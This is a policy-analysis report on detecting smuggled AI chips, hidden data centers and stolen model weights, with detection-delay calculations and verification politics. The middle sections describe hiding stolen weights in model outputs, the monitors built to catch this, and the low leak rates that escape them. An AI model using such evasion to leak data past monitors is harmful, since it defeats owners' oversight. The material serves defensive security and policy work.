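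Alarms also need to add up traffic over long periods. At 0.76 megabits per second, a thief takes about 8 gigabytes a day, which might pass as a routine backup. Over 30 days the total is 246 gigabytes, and a team that reviews monthly totals by destination should question a transfer that large.

Owners can enforce such limits more easily on storage systems and research clusters than on the servers that handle customer requests, because those servers have to send out text all day, often hundreds of gigabytes of it.

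### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An intruder who controls a server could hide stolen data in the model's answers by influencing which of several plausible words it returns, and the text would still look normal to a reader. Rinberg and colleagues propose that the owner repeat a sample of the questions on a separate, trusted server. A language model uses random numbers to choose each token, or piece of text. The trusted server uses the same random numbers, so it should produce almost the same answers. If the two servers' answers differ too often, somebody may have tampered with the first server.

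Small rounding differences between chips also change some tokens, so the owner has to allow for mismatches that don't come from theft. A thief can hide stolen data within that allowance, but only slowly. In the example Rinberg and colleagues give, the model is one terabyte and the service sends out about that much text each day. A thief could take the whole model in about a day without checks, but would need more than 200 days with them, because less than 0.5 percent of the traffic could carry stolen data. If such intruders were discovered as quickly as the spies in Mandiant's cases, more than half would lose access before they had a complete copy.

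Rinberg and colleagues give the false-positive rate as below 10^-2 in one place and as 10^-2 percent in another. The first would mean up to 10,000 false flags per million tokens and the second would mean 100, so anyone who wants to use the method would have to remeasure the rate.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tackle the false alarms by judging whole answers and adding up the evidence over time. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by:

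*factor = 1 + λ × (A − q)*

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often innocent answers contain one, and *λ* sets how strongly the monitor reacts. If *q* is 0.1 and *λ* is at its maximum of 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and an unsuspicious one halves it. The score therefore falls back after a chance mismatch but grows quickly if there is a steady excess of them. The monitor keeps seven such scores, for mismatches of different severity, and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. With these settings, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long it runs, as long as the customers' questions and the servers stay similar to those used for calibration.

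In tests on four models, the monitor caught every simulated thief who didn't know the random numbers, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and never flagged innocent traffic. When set to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, the earlier method missed all of these thieves and flagged every innocent stream. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose that setting themselves, since the earlier paper had left open how to combine tokens into an alarm.

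A thief who also knew the random numbers was much harder to catch. The table gives the share of simulated leaks that the new monitor flagged within 250 answers, at three leak rates for each model.

| Model | Slow leak | Medium leak | Fast leak | Bits per token in the fast leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 45.9% | 100% | 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% | 0% | 1.7% | 0.046 |
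| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.030 |

The last two models produce more innocent mismatches, among which a thief could hide more data. This may not matter much for the theft of a whole model. If a token takes up four bytes of text and the service sends out a terabyte a day, a leak of 0.030 bits per token would take almost three years to carry a terabyte. The thief would also need hundreds of billions of answers, far more than the 250 in the test. A longer run might expose the leak, but if the leak added few enough mismatches to stay below *q*, the monitor would never react. At the same rate, a small secret such as a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each.

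### Security levels and what outsiders can check

The most widely used scale for protecting weights comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They distinguish 38 ways of attacking and estimate which attackers could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states, according to a summary by the security company whose chief executive is a coauthor, Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The five security levels (SL) name the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop:

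| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading states' cyber units in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The same units in most of their top-priority operations |

Anthropic's 2025 measures are meant to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. They most closely match SL3, but Anthropic says it still has to improve its protection against more sophisticated insiders. The company therefore did not promise in 2025 to stop a determined intelligence service, the kind of thief to which Mandiant's 122 days are most relevant. Rinberg and colleagues intend their output checks as a step from SL3 to SL4.

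Such commitments can also change. Anthropic states in its full report that it may revise the measures, or turn them off for a model that proves not to need them.

Outsiders can read a laboratory's published promises and notice when the text changes, but they can't tell whether two people really approve each request, how many employees have access or how long the laboratory keeps its logs. An independent auditor could check those facts without publishing details that would help a thief, for example by comparing a random sample of log entries with the required approvals.

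The auditor could learn more from a drill, by trying to move a worthless file of the same size out of the protected systems without warning the security team and measuring how long the team takes to stop it. To support the suggested 95 percent standard for weights, the team would have to succeed in 59 drills out of 59. Few laboratories will want that many, but even five would show whether the delay is closer to an hour or a week. The auditor should vary the route and speed, because a real thief would avoid the ones the team has practiced.

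### Recognizing a stolen model

A company that keeps its model weights private can see how customers use the model and ban those who misuse it. This oversight becomes much harder once a model runs on somebody else's hardware, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains for models whose developers publish the weights. After a theft, the owner likewise can see little of how the thief uses the model. The owner has the best chance of detecting the stolen model if the thief sells access to it or releases it, because the owner can then test it by asking it questions.

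The first method is a fingerprint, which the owner creates by training the model to give unusual answers to a set of secret questions. Suppose there are 20 questions and an unrelated model has a 1 percent chance of giving the expected answer to each. The chance that it matches three or more is about 0.1 percent, so three matches are strong evidence of copying. If the thief has retrained the model and each answer has a 50 percent chance of surviving, the owner will almost certainly still see at least three matches, but that falls to 32 percent of the time if each answer has only a 10 percent chance of surviving.

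An owner who tests 1,000 services at that threshold can expect about one false match, and should repeat the test with 20 fresh questions on any service that matches. Each test reveals its questions to the service's operator, who can then block them.

Watermarks are hidden patterns that someone with the right key can detect. Many work by slightly shifting the choice of words while the model writes. The software that picks the words usually creates this pattern, so a thief who takes only the weights and runs them with other software avoids the watermark. To prevent this, the owner would have to build the watermark into the weights. Mensch said that the leaked copy of Mistral's model carried a watermark. If a developer gives every customer a differently marked copy, it can also trace a leaked file to the customer it came from.

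The third method is to compare ordinary outputs. The owner asks its own model and the suspected copy the same questions many times, then tests statistically whether the answers could come from the same source. Rinberg and colleagues cite two such tests, which need no access to the other company's systems. But a test for identical behavior may fail if the thief has retrained or compressed the model.

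Published error rates for identifying models may not apply to stolen ones. According to Rinberg and colleagues, a method called Token-DiFR can distinguish a model from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers within 300 tokens, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That result applies to an owner or customer who knows the random numbers used to generate each answer. An owner examining a suspected thief's service wouldn't have those numbers, so the score doesn't show how reliably the method would recognize a stolen model.

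All three methods fail if the thief never gives outsiders access to the stolen model. An intelligence service could use it internally for years, and a spy or defector might then be the only source of evidence.

### Telling theft from distillation

In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's answers. It can get those answers as a paying customer, so a rival model that gives similar answers is not proof that anyone stole the weights.

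| | Stolen weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves the owner | One large file | Many ordinary answers |
| Where the owner can notice | Storage, network, staff | Customer accounts |
| Weights of the second model | Identical until retrained | Different from the start |
| Secret questions | Usually match | Usually don't match |
| Time before the model is usable | Hours, if chips are ready | Weeks or months of collecting and training |

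Limits on outgoing data do little against distillation. Suppose a rival collects 10 billion tokens of answers. At four bytes each, they take up 40 gigabytes, a small part of a large service's traffic. If the rival spreads the collection over 1,000 accounts and 100 days, each account receives 100,000 tokens per day, which a busy programmer might use. The model's owner has to look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or questions that together cover a subject too systematically.

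The secret questions help separate the two cases, because a distilling company is unlikely to ask them by chance. Similar style or similar mistakes are weaker evidence, because two companies may have trained on the same web pages, some of which now contain text generated by the model in question.

In July 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was looking into whether Chinese companies had trained their models on the leading American ones, a practice known as distillation, which he called "IP theft". The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Models Going Rogue Fuels Debate on Cybersecurity* reports that experts disagree about how much companies such as Moonshot AI depend on distillation.

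Distillation may also become cheaper. In October 2026 the security company Xint reported a flaw in OpenAI's systems that let Xint's researchers move reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers, from one model to another. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) explains that such access could reduce the cost of distilling a rival model. A rival that can learn more from each answer needs fewer answers, so the owner has less unusual traffic to notice.

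## Estimating the chance of detection in time

An official who relies on a detection system needs two separate estimates: how likely it is that somebody is diverting chips or weights, given the signs so far, and how likely the authorities are to notice a diversion soon enough to stop it. A suspicious order raises the first estimate for one buyer, but it doesn't show how long diversions usually go unnoticed.

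### Combining indicators

The likelihood ratio of an indicator is the chance of seeing it if diversion is happening, divided by the chance of seeing it if it isn't. An analyst starts with a prior probability, the estimate before looking at the evidence, and converts it to odds. A prior of 2 percent gives odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.02. Each indicator then multiplies the odds:

*odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio 1 × likelihood ratio 2 × …*

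*probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)*

The multiplication is valid only if each ratio accounts for the signs already counted. In the earlier invented example, 40 of 2,000 first-time buyers planned to divert their chips. The table applies three signs to one of the 2,000 buyers, first as if the signs were unrelated and then with a correction. The percentages are illustrative.

| Sign | Diverters who show it | Honest buyers who show it | Ratio if unrelated | Honest buyers who show it, given the signs above | Corrected ratio |
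|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded after October 2022 | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 40% | 2.25 |
| Order exceeds power supply | 50% | 2% | 25 | 6% | 8.3 |
| Chips don't answer location checks | 90% | 2% | 45 | 60% | 1.5 |
| **Probability of diversion** | | | **98%** | | **36%** |

The correction is large because an unfinished building explains both the missing power and the silent chips. Once the analyst knows that the building lacks power, the chips' silence is hardly surprising. The same reasoning applies to two reports from one informant. If the second report adds no information, its likelihood ratio is 1.

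A search that finds nothing is also evidence that there is nothing to find, but the evidence is weak if the search was likely to miss. If officials think there is a 10 percent chance that a country has a hidden data center, and a search with a 42 percent chance of detecting one finds nothing, their estimate should fall to about 6 percent.

Base rates are harder to obtain for stolen weights than for chip buyers. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) argued that China's motives for stealing AI used to be limited but are growing, because leading models now offer an advantage in cyber operations. He added that outsiders could not test Anthropic's Mythos model, so China would have to steal it to learn what it can do. This is a reason to raise the prior for theft, but it doesn't provide a number, so an analyst can try annual probabilities of 1, 5 and 20 percent and see whether the decision changes.

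### Adding time

The simplest model of detection assumes a constant rate *r*, so that an undiscovered diversion is as likely to come to light next month as it was last month. The chance of detection by time *T* is then:

*chance = 1 − exp(−r × T)*

The median delay, by which half of all diversions have been detected, is 0.693 ÷ *r*. If the median were 18 months, for example, the chance of detection would be about 11 percent within three months and 21 percent within six. A 90 percent chance within three months would require a median of about 27 days.

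For timely warning, the analyst first subtracts the time needed to confirm the diversion and respond:

*chance of timely warning = 1 − exp(−r × (conversion time − time to confirm and respond))*

If the response takes longer than the conversion, the chance is zero under this model.

Assuming a constant detection rate can give badly wrong estimates when some diversions are much easier to find than others. If half of all schemes have a median detection delay of two months and the rest are never found, 32 percent of all schemes are found within three months. An analyst who fitted a constant rate to that figure would predict 79 percent within a year, but the true figure would be 49 percent.

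The detection rate can also change during a single project. The underwater data center that Teague and colleagues studied, for example, would be much easier to notice during construction or maintenance than at other times. Assuming a constant rate would understate the chance of early detection and overstate the chance of late detection.

### Inputs for three scenarios

The delays in the table are illustrative, although most have some basis in published evidence.

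| | Smuggled chips | Hidden site | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the diverter has | 400 H100s | 100,000 H100-equivalents | One-terabyte model |
| Time the diverter needs | 162 days (90 for shipping and installation, 72 for 10^24 FLOP) | 25 months (24 for construction, 1 for 10^26 FLOP) | 39 days (30 to find the weights, 9 to copy them) |
| Time to confirm and respond | 60 days | 6 months | 1 day |
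| Median delay if detection is fast | 8 months | 9 months | 14 days |
| Middle value | 18 months | 24 months | 122 days |
| Median delay if detection is slow | 50 months | 72 months | 400 days |

*Smuggled chips.* The fast value is the upper limit for the Houston case. The other two come from the share of smuggled chips detected so far. Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 45 percent of its central estimate of 660,000. If smuggled chips were diverted an average of 15 months before Epoch AI published its report in April 2026, a constant detection rate gives a median delay of about 17 months. If the true total was 1.6 million, the median is about 50 months. Most of the evidence comes from two very large cases, so a batch of 400 chips may well take longer to find.

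For a hidden site, the middle value matches Iran's Natanz plant, which took about two years to come to light, and the slow value matches Syria's reactor, which took about six. The fast value applies if analysts recognize the site during construction. The response time is based on the roughly six months Israel took to act on photographs of the Syrian reactor.

Such a site will also need less power in future. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same computing power would need about 51 megawatts after two years. A state might even supply that much power in secret, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

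For copied weights, the delays are Mandiant's median for all intrusions, its median for espionage, and the almost 400 days that some intruders spent on network equipment. The copying speed is 10 megabits per second. The 30 days of searching are a guess. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes state espionage organizations that have more than 1,000 staff and run years-long operations. A longer operation gives the owner more time to notice it, but a patient intruder is probably harder to notice.

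### How the scenarios measure up

The next table gives the chance of meeting each standard that has a deadline. In these estimates, a meaningful advantage from chips or the hidden site begins when the diverter can run existing models on the installed hardware. For weights, it begins with the first complete copy.

| Scenario and median delay | Detection within the conversion time | Warning with the response time | Detection before a meaningful advantage |
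|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips, 8 months | 37% | 25% | 23% |
| Smuggled chips, 18 months | 19% | 12% | 11% |
| Smuggled chips, 50 months | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| Hidden site, 9 months | 85% | 77% | 84% |
| Hidden site, 24 months | 51% | 42% | 50% |
| Hidden site, 72 months | 21% | 17% | 21% |
| Copied weights, 14 days | 86% | 85% | 86% |
| Copied weights, 122 days | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Copied weights, 400 days | 7% | 6% | 7% |

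When the estimates include response time, no row reaches the suggested targets of 80 percent for chips and 95 percent for weights. The hidden site meets the other two standards if detection is fast. Officials who prefer to weigh all factors could still call any of these chances adequate, but they would have to defend accepting a chance of, say, 12 percent.

The authorities would need a median delay of about 44 days, one-twelfth of the middle value, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the diversion of the 400 chips in time. They could reasonably decide that 400 chips are too few to justify the effort. The suggested standard for chips starts at 1,600 H100-equivalents.

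Some inputs affect the estimate more than others. The following table varies one input at a time across a plausible range and keeps the others at their middle values. The percentages are the chance of a warning that leaves enough time to respond.

| Input | Smuggled chips (middle: 12%) | Hidden site (middle: 42%) | Copied weights (middle: 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median delay, slow to fast | 5–25% | 17–77% | 6–85% |
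| Time to confirm and respond | 5–17% (120 to 14 days) | 31–50% (12 months to 1) | 13–20% (14 days to 2 hours) |
| Time the diverter needs | 4–61% (running an existing model to training with 10^25 FLOP) | 11–51% (9 months in an existing building to 30 months of construction) | 15–58% (copying takes 2.2 hours to 122 days) |

For the hidden site and the weights, the chance of detection in time depends most on the detection delay, but for the smuggled chips it depends more on which use the authorities fear. They have a 4 percent chance of detecting the diversion of 400 chips in time if the worry is that the buyer will run an existing model, and a 61 percent chance if the worry is a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Measurement cannot settle which of these uses should worry a government.

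A faster response helps less in these examples, but it can be decisive when the diverter is quick. If an insider who already has access copies the file in 2.2 hours, a team that needs a day to respond has no chance of stopping it.

### Published models of secret projects

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modeled how much computing power a secret Chinese project could hide from a US-Chinese agreement. In the group's scenario *Plan A*, the two countries jointly control nearly all AI chips and slow down AI development. A reader's comment quotes the main estimate from the group's supplement. If China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The comment gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

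The estimate assumes that China hides its chips well and that the United States carries out the plan well. According to a reply to the comment, the 1.5 million figure doesn't yet account for later detection. The project's members disagreed about the modeling and say they remain substantially uncertain.

*Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, reports that the two countries could trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips. A project with the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. With the same 24-month median delay and six-month response, a project that needs ten years has a 96 percent chance of being detected in time, compared with 42 percent for the 25-month project in the hidden site scenario.

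The ten-year deadline depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenth of the computing power would make the intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. A government that fears a single dangerous training run, or the use of stolen weights, can't rely on this deadline.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious. They conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they don't model how long such a site would stay secret.

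*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models the rate at which countries secretly succeed in building a bomb, and lets that rate change over time. In the model, the risk climbs steeply if governments delay better detectors beyond about the third year. An expected total of 0.4 successes over ten years gives a 33 percent chance of at least one. The calculation treats these events as independent, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic. Such a result can help set a prior, but it can't replace an estimate of the detection delay.

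### How much redundancy helps

Several detection methods together should find a project sooner than one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers with which governments could check each other's large-scale use of AI chips:

1. Security features built into the chips, which record or restrict what the chips do.
2. Network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips.
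3. Analog sensors, such as power meters, combined with repeat runs of some of the declared work.
4. Whistleblower programs.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. National intelligence agencies.

The paper calls the layers "largely independent" and says that each, if fully developed, could verify compliance alone. The layers that rely on people are available soonest, though their effectiveness is unclear. A violator could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The paper covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it offers little help with the 400 smuggled chips.

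If the layers are independent, their detection rates add up. In the hidden site scenario, one layer with a median delay of 72 months gives a 17 percent chance of timely warning. Six such layers have a combined median delay of 12 months and give a 67 percent chance. If the three technical layers always fail together, and so do the three that rely on people, the six are equivalent to two independent layers, with a combined median delay of 36 months and a 31 percent chance of timely warning.

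Several layers of detection could fail for the same reason. Network taps and power meters monitor declared data centers, so neither can find chips in a building that inspectors don't know about. The technical layers that cover hidden sites either lock chips or servers to permitted uses or track chips as they change hands. A state that hid older chips before an agreement began might escape both. Loyal or frightened staff may neither blow the whistle nor answer an interviewer truthfully.

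A data center at a coastal power station could weaken power monitoring and infrared imaging at the same time. It could combine two evasion techniques listed by Wasil and colleagues, placing a data center in a power plant and pumping its heat into a large body of water. They compare a combination of detection methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which the solid parts of one slice cover the holes in another, but these two methods may not cover for each other at such a site.

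If one in five secret projects had a disguise that defeated all six layers, the 67 percent chance of detection would fall to 53 percent. Adding similar layers could not raise it above 80 percent, because the disguise would defeat those too.

Spreading the chips over many small sites makes satellites less useful but requires more people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that an extremely decentralized network would probably involve many accomplices, so whistleblowers and interviews could still expose it. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the research institute MIRI, goes further and says such an operation is highly unlikely to stay secret. MIRI promotes an agreement that depends on this being true, and its confidence is hard to reconcile with the uncertain record of whistleblowing.

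### False alarms and limited staff

More alerts can slow detection. An agency that receives 300 alerts a month and can investigate 200 has a backlog of 1,200 after a year. If it investigates them in the order they arrive, a new alert waits six months, longer than the 162 days that the buyer of the 400 chips needs. If stricter criteria halved the alerts but missed a tenth of the real cases, the backlog would shrink. Once it was gone, the chance of timely warning would be about 11 percent instead of zero.

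New rules don't remove this bottleneck. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds that enforcement gaps remain even though BIS requires exporters to trace end users and has published red flags for resellers. It recommends stronger checks on intermediaries and more consistent enforcement of them, which would take more staff.

How much proof officials need depends on what a mistake would cost. They should act when:

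*probability of diversion × benefit of stopping it > probability of innocence × cost of acting wrongly*

If stopping a diversion is worth $5 million and a month's delay costs an honest buyer $200,000, a seller should hold the delivery when the probability of diversion is above about 4 percent. The buyer in the first table, at 36 percent, is well above that threshold. Blacklisting an honest company might cost it $20 million, so blacklisting would require a probability above 80 percent.

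### What follows detection

In 1961, the American strategist Fred Iklé asked what should happen after an arms control violation is detected. The question matters as much for AI, because a warning protects nobody if no one responds to it. Daley (2026), a Canadian professor who studies AI and strategy, argues in *Proving the Negative* that discovering a forbidden training run after the model exists and has been copied provides "information, not a warning". He wants agreements to include monitoring during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and graduated consequences such as extra inspections or the suspension of market access.

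Late discovery can still deter smugglers. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a rule from cryptography under which cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. For a smuggler who expects to earn $10 million, a 12 percent chance of detection requires a penalty above $83 million. If the median delay before discovery is 18 months, the chance of detection within two years is 60 percent, and a penalty of $17 million is enough.

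The threat of a penalty after discovery works against a company with assets to lose. It is much weaker against a state that expects a decisive military advantage, because by the time the diversion is discovered, nobody may be able to impose the penalty. The threat also fails if governments reveal in advance that they will do nothing, so they should agree on the response before the first case.

### Who decides how much doubt is acceptable

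Even a perfect estimate doesn't show whether a 77 percent chance of timely warning is enough. Daley illustrates this with the early 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. In Daley's account, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not technical calculations. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

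Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which distinguishes what instruments can detect from what governments consider adequate. Technical evidence limits the plausible range, but political actors choose within it and can exploit real uncertainty. For example, a country could muffle a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, but how well this would work depended on the geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban assumed the easiest conditions for cheating, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of getting caught.

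The scenarios allow the same maneuver. A single formula gives a 17 percent chance of timely warning for a hidden site with a 72-month delay, and a 77 percent chance when the delay is nine months. An opponent of an AI agreement could cite the first result and a supporter the second.

The calculation is still useful because it can show whether two officials disagree about the detection delay, which tests could narrow down, or about how much risk to accept, which tests can't settle. It can also rule out some claims. If the median delay is 18 months, for example, nobody can honestly promise a 90 percent chance of detection within three months. Daley proposes testing claims of evasion against scenarios both sides agreed on beforehand, with independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. Opponents could still demand more certainty, but they would find it harder to invent a new technical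 objection whenever an agreement was close.

Closer monitoring also reveals secrets. Daley cites work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the access that reassures one side can also show it weaknesses in the other that it could exploit in a war. A missile silo is easy to recognize from a distance, but an AI cluster may serve businesses, intelligence agencies and the military at once. An inspector who checks a cluster for a forbidden training run could therefore also learn how fast the country can mobilize its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

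Better analysis can either reduce or increase the risk that monitoring exposes secrets. Regular summaries of chip use could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with hiring and power records, and a rival could reanalyze the stored data years later with better tools. Daley describes a resulting loop in which fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and domestic critics on the other side use that doubt to demand still more access.

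Monitoring could be designed to reveal only whether a country has complied. Daley calls this "filterability" and says the inspected side should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend techniques that protect confidential data, devices that both sides have examined, and limits that keep small-scale computing out of the system. Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow tasks, but this doesn't show that a whole system would withstand a hostile state.

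Rival governments also have to share an interest in being warned. Daley thinks they might if neither side expects a small lead to last. A country that believes its lead could become permanent has little reason to give its rival any warning, even if the monitoring is discreet.

Governments that do want warning can at least weigh it explicitly against the information that monitoring would reveal. In the hidden site scenario, cutting the median delay from 24 months to nine raises the chance of timely warning from 42 to 77 percent. Negotiators can ask which additional records or visits would shorten the delay that much, and what else those would reveal.

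Joint tests could provide better estimates of detection delays before any treaty exists. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks two decades is too long for AI and proposes short, repeated exercises, which could begin unofficially. If one team hid a small cluster or a test file and another recorded how long it took to find, analysts could begin to replace the illustrative delays with measured ones.
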